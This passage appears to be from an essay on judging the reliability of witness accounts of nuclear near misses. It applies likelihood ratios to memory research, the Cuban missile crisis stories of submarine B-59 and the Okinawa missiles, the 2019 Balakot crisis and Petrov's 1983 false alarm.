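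The silence of other witnesses is harder to weigh. Suppose only one person has described an incident that twenty people must have known about if it happened. If each of the other nineteen had a 10 percent chance of speaking up about a real incident, the chance that all of them would keep quiet is 13.5 percent. If nothing happened, they had nothing to tell, so their silence cuts the odds that the incident was real by a factor of about seven. But if secrecy rules had reduced each person's chance of talking to 1 percent, the chance that all nineteen would keep quiet is 83 percent, and their silence barely changes the odds. Both calculations assume that each person decided independently whether to talk, which would be wrong if they had all signed the same oath. The disputed stories about the submarine B-59 and the missiles on Okinawa in October 1962 both raise questions of this kind.

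### John Dean and the White House tapes

Honest people also tell false stories, and psychologists have occasionally been able to check how false. In June 1973 John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel, gave the Senate committee investigating Watergate a 245-page statement on the White House's attempt to cover up its part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's offices. The statement described dozens of meetings, but Dean had no notes or diary and used newspaper cuttings to work out what he had been doing at the time. The committee then discovered that Nixon had secretly taped conversations in the Oval Office. Ulric Neisser's *John Dean's Memory* (1981) compares Dean's testimony about two of the meetings with transcripts of the tapes.

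The first meeting took place on 15 September 1972, nine months before Dean testified. Dean said that Nixon had asked him to sit down, praised his work, and seemed pleased that the indictments had gone no higher than Gordon Liddy, one of the organisers of the burglary. Dean also remembered warning that the affair might one day unravel. The transcript of that opening conversation contains almost none of this. But later in the meeting, Dean told Nixon that nothing would "come crashing down". Nixon did eventually compliment Dean on plugging leaks, but Dean had forgotten it. Neisser thinks Dean was remembering the meeting as he felt it should have gone.

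Cross-examination did little to expose the errors. Senator Baker pressed Dean repeatedly for Nixon's exact words. Dean admitted that he could not recall one remark, then vouched for others that Nixon had not made. Neisser thought the questioning may have made Dean more believable.

Dean did much better on the meeting of 21 March 1973, when he spent an hour telling Nixon how serious the situation had become. He had prepared this report in advance and remembered its substance well. He had warned Nixon of a cancer close to the presidency, but he wrongly told the senators he had added that it would kill the president himself. Nixon's chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, then joined them for another 45 minutes, which Dean almost completely forgot. Nixon said several times that day that he could find a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the offer but dated it to 13 March, though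 the transcript for that day contains no such remark. He said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he made it.

Yet Dean was right that Nixon knew of the cover-up and wanted it to succeed, which was what mattered most to the committee. Neisser's explanation is that Dean remembered well what came up repeatedly, but attached it to particular occasions that he remembered badly. Neisser called such memories "repisodic".

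This is discouraging for anyone who studies near misses, because a near miss usually happens once. A missile officer who sat through hundreds of drills and several alerts should be a good witness to how crews handled launch orders. But the officer may have combined several of those nights into one, and would describe the result sincerely. Dean was probably a worse witness than most, since Neisser thought him unusually ambitious and self-centred. But he was recalling conversations from only three and nine months earlier, whereas many of the best-known accounts of the Cold War come from people recalling events decades later.

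### Memories of 11 September, ten years on

The best evidence on longer delays comes from ordinary people's memories of hearing shocking news. Hirst, Phelps and colleagues (2015), in *A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack*, surveyed people across the United States within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and again 11 months, about three years and almost ten years later. Of the 2,117 people who returned the first survey, 202 completed all four. Respondents answered six questions about how they had learned of the attacks, such as where they were and who told them.

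After 11 months, 63 percent of the answers matched those in the first survey. After ten years, about 60 percent did, so nearly all the forgetting had happened in the first year. Average confidence stayed above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. At ten years, the correlation between confidence and consistency was 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. People also tended to repeat their errors. One participant said in the first survey that she had been making breakfast in a kitchen. A year later she remembered folding laundry in her dormitory, and in the last two surveys she remembered ironing there.

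Hirst and colleagues could measure only consistency, because the first answers might themselves have been wrong. Their participants had heard about a disaster, not taken part in one, and nobody has followed them for forty years. Still, the early levelling-off suggests that the age of a story should matter less to a forecaster than whether the witness put it on record in the first few weeks. An account first given after three years may be no better than one first given after ten. Notes from the time help, though perhaps not as much as people expect. *Brown-Schmidt's study shows benefits, limits of contemporaneous notetaking on memory for conversation* (Vanderbilt University, 2023) reports that people who write up a conversation remember more of it later than their partners do, but not necessarily more accurately.

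Memory for the attacks themselves held up better, at least for the main facts. After ten years, 88 percent still knew how many planes the hijackers had taken, compared with 95 percent in the first week. Scores for naming the two airlines fell from 88 to 56 percent. Witnesses to a near miss probably also remember reliably that something frightening happened, but remember poorly who spoke first or how many minutes passed. How close the incident came to catastrophe often depends on those details. A forecaster may therefore have good reason to believe a witness that there was an alarm, but much less reason to trust their account of how it ended.

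One result in the study shows how a film can change what people remember. In the first week, 90 percent of people knew where President Bush had been during the attacks. That fell to 60 percent after 11 months, then rose to 85 percent by the third survey. Michael Moore's documentary *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which has a long shot of Bush hearing the news, had come out three months before that survey. Among people who had seen it, correct answers rose from 59 to 90 percent. The film made their memories more accurate, but anyone who treated their answers as independent confirmation of the film would be counting the same evidence twice. The same could happen after a television documentary about a nuclear near miss.

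*What People Believe about How Memory Works* reports that 47.6 percent of Americans in a representative survey agreed that the memory of an event does not change once formed. Of 16 memory experts, 15 disagreed, and the other did not know or found the question unclear. Many readers will therefore probably trust a confident veteran's vivid story more than the evidence warrants.

### Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*

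The Cuban missile crisis is a rare case where a famous memoir can be compared with recordings. President Kennedy taped many of his meetings with his advisory group, ExComm. His brother Robert, the attorney general, drafted an account of the crisis, *Thirteen Days*, which Theodore Sorensen completed and edited for publication in 1969. In *Robert Caro and the Mythical Cuban Missile Crisis*, Sheldon Stern, a historian at the Kennedy Library for 23 years, checks some of the memoir's claims against the tapes.

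Robert Kennedy wrote that in the first five days the group spent more time on the moral question of whether a great power should attack a small country without warning than on anything else, but this question is not one of the main themes on the tapes. He also wrote that the president stayed away from some meetings so that people would speak freely, but the president attended every meeting held while he was in Washington.

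In the book, Robert Kennedy is a voice of restraint, but on the first day of the meetings he argued for a full invasion, rejected a blockade, and suggested staging an incident at the American naval base in Cuba as a pretext. On 27 October he opposed trading the American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. Stern, writing for History News Network, accepts that he later supported the blockade, but only briefly and reluctantly.

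McNamara also revised his part in the crisis. On its last Saturday he told the meeting that the United States needed to "really escalate". Within a year he was telling the president that the two of them had tried to limit action against Soviet ships, although McNamara had supported Robert Kennedy's hard line on enforcing the blockade. Stern believes that several advisers deliberately obscured what they had said. Some of this may have been flattering memory like Dean's, but a forecaster who relies on their accounts will be misled either way.

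The tapes prove that the crisis happened, so r for 1962 stays at 1. They do affect how dangerous it looks, since a president surrounded by cautious advisers is less likely to go to war than one whose brother wants an invasion. They also give us reason to be careful with Sorensen's account. He recalled that Robert Kennedy never took a position of his own in the first week, which is plainly wrong. Sorensen is the only source for the president's odds of between one in three and even, and so for the top of Hellman's range, though he may still have reported those odds correctly.

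Fifteen years after the release of the tapes, Stern complained in History News Network that the portrayal of Robert Kennedy as mild in *Thirteen Days* still appeared in the work of good historians, including Michael Dobbs and Robert Caro. When a forecaster finds the same scene in five books, all five may rely on the same witness.

### Reasons to talk and reasons to keep quiet

Fame, book sales and a political cause give people reasons to tell a story, while loyalty to comrades, shame and secrecy oaths give them reasons to keep quiet. Each motive can change both the chance that a witness tells a true story and the chance that they tell a false one, so knowing whether it encourages or discourages speaking is not enough to decide how much weight an account deserves. Suppose a witness would tell a true story 50 percent of the time and an invented or exaggerated one 5 percent of the time, for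 a likelihood ratio of 10. If a book contract raises these chances to 80 and 20 percent, the public hears more true stories, but the ratio for each story falls to 4.

A story that shames its teller is usually more credible. An officer who admits to having panicked and nearly fired a missile looks bad whether or not it happened, so few people would invent such a confession. A secrecy oath, however, deters people with real secrets to reveal but not people who invent an incident. Suppose the chance that someone tells a story is 50 percent if the incident happened and 5 percent if it didn't. If an oath cuts the first chance to 10 percent and leaves the second unchanged, the ratio between them falls from 10 to 2. So a forecaster shouldn't give a story extra credit just because the teller claims to be breaking an oath.

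Mike Pompeo's memoir *Never Give an Inch*, published in January 2023, is a good test of how to handle motives. In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir. India responded with an air strike on Balakot in Pakistan, and the next day Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured the pilot. Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, was at a summit in Hanoi. As The Wire (2023) reported, he wrote that his Indian counterpart woke him that night, believing that Pakistan had begun preparing nuclear weapons for a strike. Pakistan's army chief, General Bajwa, told Pompeo this was untrue, but believed that India was preparing its own nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote that American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that it was mistaken.

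Pompeo had plenty to gain. *US averted nuclear war between India, Pakistan*, an AFP report in The Daily Star, described him as a likely presidential contender, and in his story American diplomacy prevents a nuclear war. He also got a basic detail wrong, or at least left it unclear, by calling his Indian counterpart "him" when the foreign minister was a woman, Sushma Swaraj. She had died by the time the book appeared. Given Dean's case, a slip of this kind should lower r only a little, but it makes the call harder to check because nobody can be sure whom to ask.

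The replies did not settle the matter. Swaraj's successor, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, objected to Pompeo's insulting description of her, but his reported response did not address the nuclear claim. According to Oneindia's *US distances itself from Mike Pompeo's claim*, a State Department spokesman said only that Pompeo was speaking as a private citizen. In *Disingenuous Narratives*, Faheem, a retired Pakistani air vice marshal, accused Pompeo of exaggerating for his own glory. He asked why Pakistan, which had just won the air battle, would jump straight to nuclear weapons when it had many smaller steps available. That is a reasonable argument, although a government might ready its weapons as a precaution without meaning to use them. Faheem also has his own side to defend, and in the same article he accuses India of staging the original bombing.

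John Bolton, the national security adviser, was in Hanoi too and published his memoir in 2020. ThePrint's *India-Pakistan Balakot tensions were never really a crisis 'in substance'* quotes him as saying that the crisis passed after hours of phone calls, perhaps because there had never really been one. Bolton used the episode to argue that people should take the spread of nuclear weapons more seriously. A more frightening account would have supported that argument better, so his doubt deserves some weight. Lisa Curtis, who handled South Asia at the White House, described the calls to both governments in an interview with the Stimson Center (2022) and did not mention nuclear preparations. The interviewers did not ask about any, so her silence is only weak evidence that there were none.

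Other accounts suggest a threat to use conventional missiles. Arms Control Association's *The Pulwama Crisis*, published within months of the crisis, describes reports that India considered several such strikes, but calls the nuclear risk "extremely low". The Week's *9 missiles from India pointed towards Pakistan* (2024) quotes the memoir of Ajay Bisaria, then India's envoy in Islamabad, in which Pakistan's foreign secretary tells Western ambassadors that nine Indian missiles could be launched that day. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear dangers, notes that other versions give the number as six or twelve, and that the threat may have been a bluff. Leaders on both sides have since insisted that it was real, but both had reason to look resolute.

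Pompeo's story contains several claims, and each needs its own r. American officials almost certainly spent hours on the phone calming both sides, since Pompeo, Bolton and Curtis all describe it. There is perhaps a 70 percent chance that an Indian official told Pompeo about Pakistani nuclear preparations. Pompeo was on the call, but so far only he has described it. Even one of his critics, the Pakistani research institute CISS, argues that Indian diplomats misinformed the Americans, which would mean he reported the call correctly.

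The evidence that Pakistan was actually preparing its weapons is weak. Pompeo was in Hanoi and did not see any preparations, Bajwa denied them, and Pompeo wrote that his staff had to persuade India that they were not happening. A forecaster should probably set r at 10 percent or less for the preparations. But India could have escalated because it mistakenly believed Pakistan was preparing, so the false alarm may belong on a list of near misses even though the preparations do not.

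## Two disputed accounts from October 1962: the submarine B-59 and the Okinawa missiles

Two famous stories from the Cuban missile crisis also need to be split into separate claims, as Pompeo's did. In the first, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo. In the second, American missile crews on Okinawa received a launch order by mistake. Both events supposedly happened on 27 October 1962, Washington time, and nobody has yet published a 1962 document that mentions either.

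### B-59 in the American logs

Four Soviet diesel submarines left the far north of Russia for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear torpedo as well as conventional ones. Valentin Savitsky commanded one of them, B-59. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the four-boat brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the political officer, were also on board. By the evening of 27 October, the Americans had been hunting B-59 for more than a day. Its batteries were nearly flat, and the temperature inside had passed 45°C.

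The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that collects declassified files, compiled a chronology from the American destroyers' deck logs. At 16:59 the *Beale* began dropping practice depth charges, whose loud bang served as a signal to surface. At 17:29 the *Cony* dropped five hand grenades for the same purpose. B-59 surfaced at about 20:50. Komarov (2022), in *Подводники в Карибском кризисе* ("Submariners in the Caribbean Crisis"), adds from the *Beale*'s log that at 20:52 an aircraft began flying over the submarine to illuminate and photograph it. B-59 stayed on the surface for almost two days to recharge its batteries, then dived without warning and escaped.

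These times are a useful check on the crew's memories. Arkhipov recalled surfacing at dawn on 28 October, and another officer said it was about four in the morning. Both were wrong by local time, but Komarov points out that it was about four in the morning in Moscow when the submarine surfaced, so the men may have been remembering the clock on board. Arkhipov also recalled nine destroyers around the submarine, but there were never that many. A witness can be wrong about such details and still remember correctly whether his captain called for a nuclear torpedo. The logs can't settle that, because the Americans didn't know the torpedo existed.

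### How the story came out

The submarine commanders drafted a report in December 1962 for a debriefing in Moscow the following month. The National Security Archive (2022) describes the draft and thinks Arkhipov probably wrote it. The draft doesn't mention an incident on B-59. But if Savitsky had called for a nuclear torpedo without permission, his fellow officers would probably have protected him by leaving it out, so the omission barely lowers r. The draft does report that a torpedo attack on another submarine, B-36, missed, so the commanders were evidently willing to report alarming incidents when the Americans were to blame.

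The journalist Alexander Mozgovoi first published the story in 1995, in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda*. His source was Vadim Orlov, who in 1962 was a 25-year-old lieutenant in charge of B-59's radio-intercept team. Mozgovoi later printed a longer version in a book, where *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes about four hours of explosions that felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. In Orlov's account, Savitsky had been unable to contact Moscow, and after an especially violent blast he ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that the war might already have started, and added, "We will die, but we will sink them all". While the boat was still under water, he then consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov, got his temper under control and decided to surface.

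Arkhipov (1997) replied to the 1995 article in a speech at a Moscow conference, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. He called the article part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces, but he didn't say that it was false. He described American planes flying 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower with their searchlights on and firing their cannon past the boat. A commander might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, he said, and once the boat was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been aiming at it. But the lights had blinded Savitsky so badly that he could not give any orders, and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the planes were firing wide. Arkhipov used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the article's headline, and he didn't mention anything he had done himself.

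The National Security Archive takes the speech as implicit confirmation that Savitsky nearly used the torpedo. That goes too far, since Arkhipov said Savitsky was in no state to give orders. Still, Arkhipov was angry, and if he had known the story was invented, he could have said so. His evasiveness is therefore mild evidence that there was an order. The speech is much better evidence for the scare on the conning tower, which he saw for himself.

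Orlov repeated his story at a conference in Havana in October 2002, and it became world news. *Near Disaster in '62 Missile Crisis Comes to Light*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that conference participants learned how close an American depth charge had come to a submarine with a nuclear warhead. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said that Arkhipov had saved the world.

Nikolai Shumkov, who had commanded another of the submarines, B-130, told a Russian newspaper that this had not happened. He said that only the defence minister could authorise a nuclear torpedo, and that Orlov could not have been close enough to overhear Savitsky and Arkhipov. Shumkov had fired nuclear torpedoes in tests, so he knew the procedure well. But he was not on B-59, and Savitsky could have given an order without authorisation. The rules may also have been looser than Shumkov said. According to the National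 Security Archive (2012), the captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull.

In 2012 Ryurik Ketov, the commander of B-4, told the Archive a different version, in which Savitsky gave the order after the boat had surfaced. According to Ketov, Savitsky thought the planes were attacking, panicked, and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signaller with bulky equipment was blocking the way down. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling to them and called Savitsky back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov wasn't on B-59 either, so he must have heard this from someone else.

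Anatoly Leonenko was on board as commander of B-59's torpedo department. According to the memoir that Komarov quotes, Savitsky gave two orders. He gave the first while the boat was submerged, sending Leonenko to ready the stern tubes, which held ordinary homing torpedoes for self-defence. A petty officer objected that this meant war and that the men had fiancées waiting at home, and Leonenko had to swear at the crew to get them moving. Leonenko then reported back to the control room, and the boat surfaced in the dark.

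Savitsky, Arkhipov and a signaller climbed to the bridge. Planes came in low, firing so loudly that the men in the control room could not hear one another. Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and told the crew to ready tube 1, which held the nuclear torpedo, and tube 2. The signaller got stuck in the hatch with his searchlight and delayed Savitsky. Arkhipov noticed a destroyer flashing a signal and cancelled the dive.

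| Teller | Where he was | Savitsky's order | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, probably near the control room | To ready the nuclear torpedo, given under water | Savitsky calmed down after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | On B-59's conning tower | None mentioned | Savitsky was blinded, then saw that the planes were firing wide |
| Shumkov | On B-130 | None | Not applicable |
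| Ketov | On B-4 | To dive and ready the nuclear torpedo, given on the surface | The signaller was in the way, and Arkhipov called Savitsky back |
| Leonenko | On B-59, in the control room | To ready ordinary torpedoes under water, then tubes 1 and 2 on the surface | The signaller got stuck, and Arkhipov cancelled the dive |

### What the versions have in common

Orlov, Arkhipov and Leonenko all describe an exhausted crew and American planes that seemed to be shooting at them. Peace News, summarising Serhii Plokhy's book *Nuclear Folly*, reports a similar memory from Gary Slaughter, an American signaller on the *Cony*, who saw a plane drop incendiary devices to set off its camera. His captain then had him flash an apology to the submarine.

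Slaughter's memories appeared in an American book in 2002 and in Russian in 2007, so later Soviet accounts of the signalling may have been influenced by them. But the scare itself almost certainly happened, because Arkhipov had already described the planes in 1997 and the *Beale*'s log shows them overhead at 20:52.

The accounts agree much less about the nuclear torpedo. Orlov and Leonenko both say that Savitsky called for it, but at different moments. Peace News reconciles them by supposing that he called for it twice, and counts Leonenko as a witness to both orders. In the passage Komarov quotes, however, the underwater order Leonenko describes concerned only the ordinary torpedoes in the stern. Orlov may have combined the two orders in memory, as John Dean combined separate meetings with Nixon. The Archive counts Viktor Mikhailov, another officer on board, as a further witness to the nuclear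 order, but the passages Komarov prints from Mikhailov's memoir concern only the heat, the hunt and the searchlights.

Only Orlov reported Savitsky's shouted words, and he did so more than thirty years later. The course on which B-59 surfaced also casts slight doubt on his version. On 24 October the Americans had sent Moscow a notice explaining that small explosions were a signal to surface, and asking submarines to come up heading east. The commanders later said they had never received it, yet B-59 came up heading due east. This may be a coincidence, as Komarov allows. But if Savitsky did know about the signal, he had less reason to think the explosions meant war.

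Arkhipov's part is uncertain too. In Orlov's version, he is one of two men Savitsky consults. Leonenko and Ketov say he stopped the dive. Arkhipov himself never claimed any credit. Savitsky left no memoir. His widow told Komarov that Savitsky and Arkhipov had disagreed about the events, but Komarov doesn't explain how. Komarov accepts that Savitsky may have called for tubes 1 and 2 in the heat of the moment, but dismisses as fake the story that Arkhipov overruled a decision to fire. These views are consistent, because a captain can order a torpedo readied without having decided to fire it.

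### How likely is it that Savitsky gave the order?

Suppose that, before hearing any witness, a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that a captain in Savitsky's position would call for the nuclear torpedo, and then assigns likelihood ratios of 5 to Leonenko's account, 2 to Orlov's and 1.5 to Arkhipov's evasive speech. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios raises r to 79 percent. A more sceptical forecaster with the same prior might use 3 for Leonenko, 1.5 for Orlov and 1 for Arkhipov, and would get 53 percent. Ketov's account adds little, because he may have heard the story from Leonenko or from someone who had talked to him.

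A reasonable range for the probability that the order was given is therefore about 50 to 80 percent. Without Leonenko's account, the same two calculations give 27 and 43 percent, so his account is the strongest evidence for the story. He was responsible for the torpedoes and in a good position to hear the order. He also contradicts the famous version about when the order was given, which would be odd if he had simply borrowed the story. For Orlov's underwater scene, with its shouted lines, r should be lower, perhaps 15 to 30 percent.

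The Russian navy's files on Operation Kama, the submarines' mission to Cuba, are the most likely place to find an answer, but they are still secret, and Komarov doubts that anyone will find the order written down. Nobody made sound recordings, the navy later destroyed the rough pencil logs, and Savitsky would not have let anyone enter a breach of the rules in the fair copy of the log. Finding nothing in the files would therefore lower r only slightly, but a single sentence about the order, perhaps in a report by Maslennikov, would raise it almost to 1.

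### John Bordne and the Mace missiles

By October 1962 the United States was installing Mace B cruise missiles on Okinawa, each with a warhead of about 1.1 megatons. It planned four sites with eight missiles apiece. Each site had two control centres, each with a crew of seven. John Bordne, a young airman, belonged to a crew at Bolo Point, the first site to become operational.

*U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa* (Ota, 2015), a report for the Japanese news agency Kyodo, brought Bordne's story to the public. Seven months later, *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) gave a fuller version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to Bordne, in the early hours of 28 October a major on Okinawa radioed the usual time check and weather report, followed by a string of code. He said that all three parts of the code matched those the crew held, which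 meant that they were to launch their missiles.

Bordne says that Captain William Bassett, who led the crew, hesitated for two reasons. American forces were still at DEFCON 2, the second-highest state of alert, and a launch order should have come only at DEFCON 1. Also, three of his four targets were outside the Soviet Union. He asked the major to repeat the message and received the same code.

A lieutenant in another crew, whose targets were all Soviet, then told his men to go ahead with the launch. Bassett had a fellow officer send two armed airmen to shoot the lieutenant if he tried to launch without confirmation. Bassett then telephoned the major and demanded that he either raise the alert level or cancel the order. The major cancelled it, and Bordne says a court martial followed.

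Bordne said he heard only Bassett's side of the telephone calls, so the parts of his account about other crews are mostly second-hand. Bassett died in 2011. Ota reported that another Okinawa veteran had confirmed Bordne's story on condition of anonymity, but did not say whether the man was on duty that night.

Tovish found Bordne truthful on matters he could check, but wrote that such an important incident should not depend on one man's word. The *Bulletin* added a note with comments from two specialists. Daniel Ellsberg, who had advised the Defense Department during the crisis, argued that publication might force the government to release its records. Bruce Blair, a Princeton researcher on nuclear command, thought the story plausible because similar mistakes had happened. He wrote that an aircrew on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise order during the 1967 Middle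 East war. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command, which ran the long-range bombers and missiles, sent an exercise launch order as a real one.

Blair's cases make a mistaken order on Okinawa easier to believe, though they are not evidence that one was sent. Still, *Training and Deployment of America's Nuclear Cold Warriors in Asia*, a later article by army veterans of Okinawa, lists the launch order as a fact.

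### The other veterans' objections

George Mindling, who maintained Mace missiles in Germany and co-wrote a history of them, set out the case against Bordne in 2016. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, Mindling (2025) says he found no record of Pacific forces going to DEFCON 2. As far as he could discover, only Strategic Air Command did so, and it did not control the Okinawa missiles. This undermines Bassett's main reason for doubt. But Larry Havemann, another Okinawa veteran, also remembered DEFCON 2 when he spoke to Kyodo. If the memory is wrong, other veterans make the same mistake, so it is weak evidence about whether Bordne's crew received an order.

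Mindling also quotes Carlo Croce, a launch officer on Okinawa from 1965, who said that crews had no launch keys and no pouches of the kind Bordne described. Croce arrived more than two years after the crisis, and procedures may have changed by then. Bill Horn, who served at Bolo Point in 1962, told Mitchell about a sealed canvas bag that held the countdown instructions (*Seconds Away From Midnight*, 2012). Croce's statement about the pouches is therefore weak evidence against Bordne's account.

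The targets are a bigger problem for Bordne's account. Croce said that crews didn't know them. Mitchell also calculates that the missile's range put almost all of the Soviet Union out of reach, except perhaps Vladivostok, so a trained crew should hardly have been surprised that most of their targets were outside it. Bordne also said that the crew could have pushed a partly opened launch door the rest of the way by hand, which is doubtful because, according to Mindling, the doors weighed 100 tons.

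Bordne's story also seems to have grown. Tovish wrote that Bordne had kept it to himself for more than fifty years, until the Air Force gave him permission to speak. But Mindling heard a version from Bordne in 2006 or 2007, and left it out of his book because he could not verify it. Mindling doesn't remember any armed airmen or half-open doors in that version. In 2012 Bordne, Horn and Havemann talked to Mitchell at length about the crisis. Mitchell's article describes their fear at DEFCON 2 but no launch order. Bordne may have been willing to tell a fellow missile veteran something he would not yet tell a reporter. Still, one would expect these changes if he had embellished a real but less dramatic memory over the years.

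Horn told Mitchell that he was locked underground at Bolo Point for 48 hours during the crisis, waiting for launch orders on the red telephone, which never rang. This does not quite contradict Bordne, whose order came by radio, possibly during someone else's shift. Havemann's memories cast more doubt on the story. He was at the Onna site, which he remembered as still unfinished, and its crew would have had to improvise by loading the warheads themselves. The order therefore could not have launched the 32 missiles reported in Tovish's article. The three working sites could have launched at most 24.

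### How many people should have known

If three sites were working, six crews, 42 men in all, were on duty for the broadcast. The major's staff and everyone at the court martial would also have known. Mindling asked about the story at a reunion of missile veterans in October 2015, with members of the Okinawa group in the room, and nobody had heard of it. Travis Tritten, a reporter for the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes*, had heard from about six veterans who thought the story was false, and Joe Perkins, who ran the veterans' association, had not heard even a rumour of it (emails between Perkins and Tritten, 2015). Perkins wasn't a neutral judge, though, because he felt the story harmed fellow airmen.

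Suppose that Bordne's account and Ota's anonymous witness would together justify an r of 30 percent. About 40 other men would have been on duty. If each had a 5 percent chance of speaking out about a real launch order by 2015, the chance that all 40 would keep quiet is 13 percent, and their silence lowers r to about 5 percent. If secrecy had cut each man's chance of speaking to 2 percent, r would be about 16 percent. If only Bolo Point was working, the silence would be weaker evidence because it would come from about a dozen men, but Bordne would also be wrong about the crews at the other sites.

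This silence is the strongest evidence against the story. The signs of embellishment lower r further, so about 2 to 10 percent seems fair for a valid launch order. Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on Bordne's shift, and thinks fading memory then exaggerated it. A practice or garbled message that frightened the crew for a few minutes is more likely, at perhaps 20 to 40 percent. A forecaster who includes that milder event in a list of near misses should give it a much lower closeness than a real launch order.

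Air Force records could settle the Okinawa account more easily than Russian files could settle the story of B-59. The most useful would be the records of Bordne's unit, the 873rd Tactical Missile Squadron, and of its parent group, the 498th, along with the papers of the inquest and court martial. The National Security Archive had requested records by the time Tovish's article appeared. Mindling also suggests checking maintenance files to see whether the missiles already had electronic locks that would have prevented an unauthorised launch.

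Savitsky could have left an embarrassing order out of his log, but a court martial would have produced records that neither Bassett nor the major controlled. If a thorough search of complete records found no trial of a major from Okinawa in late 1962 or 1963, r for Bordne's full story would fall almost to zero.

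## How close an incident came to catastrophe

In October 1973, when Israel's war against Egypt and Syria was going badly, the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, asked the prime minister, Golda Meir, to let the head of the nuclear agency start preparing a nuclear demonstration. She refused. The story was only a rumour for decades, until Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to one of Meir's senior advisers, described the request in a 2008 interview. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) includes the war among 13 cases of near nuclear use.

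A forecaster could believe Azaryahu completely and still think the danger was remote. For a catastrophe to follow, Meir would have had to agree, engineers to ready a weapon, the government to decide to set it off, and the demonstration to lead to an attack on someone. Better evidence that Dayan made the request would raise r but wouldn't make any of those later steps more likely, so the forecaster needs to estimate closeness, p, separately.

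### Counting the barriers that remained

The usual method is to list every barrier that remained between the incident and the catastrophe, estimate the probability that each would fail given that the earlier ones had failed, and multiply these probabilities.

Suppose a satellite reports an attack that isn't happening. For a war to follow, a second sensor must seem to confirm the report, senior officers must believe it, and the head of government must order a launch. If each of these three steps has a one in ten chance of happening, and they are independent, the probability p that the false alarm leads to war is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000.

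Now suppose that one false alarm in ten happens during a crisis, when radar crews are nervous and everyone half expects an attack, and that each barrier then fails half the time. In calm periods each barrier fails only 5.6 percent of the time, so its overall failure rate is still 10 percent.

| Barrier | Chance of failing if the barriers are independent | Chance of failing, after the earlier failures, if a crisis weakens all three |
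|---|---|---|
| Second sensor | 10% | 10% |
| Senior officers | 10% | 28% |
| Head of government | 10% | 46% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The danger is thirteen times greater, even though testing each barrier separately would give the same 10 percent failure rate in both cases. If the second sensor fails, the chance that the alarm has come during a crisis rises from 10 to 50 percent, so the officers are more likely to fail too.

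Barriers can also weaken one another. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes a false alarm that leads one country to raise the readiness of its forces while it checks the alarm. The other country notices and raises its own readiness, which the first country takes as confirmation.

A crisis may also skip steps. In three workshops in 2024, the Carnegie Endowment asked 36 experts to estimate the chance that a hypothetical crisis would cross each of six thresholds, such as a nuclear alert or the first nuclear explosion in the region. The experts could also give a probability for skipping a threshold, such as nuclear use without a prior alert. An analyst who only multiplies the probabilities of each step in a single sequence leaves out these skips and underestimates the total probability. The experts' estimates varied widely, partly because they disagreed about which paths were most likely.

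The starting point of the chain has to match the list of incidents. A forecaster who counts every false alarm should use the p of a typical false alarm, which probably never gets past the first check. A forecaster who counts only the alarms that reached a head of government should use a much higher p, because several barriers had already failed by then. Multiplying the number of all false alarms by this higher p would greatly overstate the risk.

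### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, standing in for a sick colleague, was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the control centre outside Moscow. A siren went off and the word "launch" lit up on a red screen. Four more launch warnings followed, and the message changed to "missile strike". In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he remembered that at first he couldn't move.

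Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He told the BBC that he had thought the odds were 50-50 and had relaxed only after 23 minutes without an explosion. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

A false alarm was especially dangerous that month. On 1 September, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise American attack since 1981.

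Petrov's former superior, Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the incident public. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020) dates his disclosure to a 1993 interview. Petrov told the Associated Press that he would have forgotten the night "like a bad dream" if Votintsev had kept quiet (*32 years ago, this man saved the world*, The Times of Israel, 2015).

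This account is much better sourced than the B-59 story. Votintsev had little to gain by revealing that a system under his command had failed, and he spoke before anyone had made Petrov famous. A semi-official Russian history also mentions the alarm, although it gives the month as July, and describes a stern conversation between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. A forecaster can therefore set r close to 1 for the false alarm and for Petrov's report that it was false.

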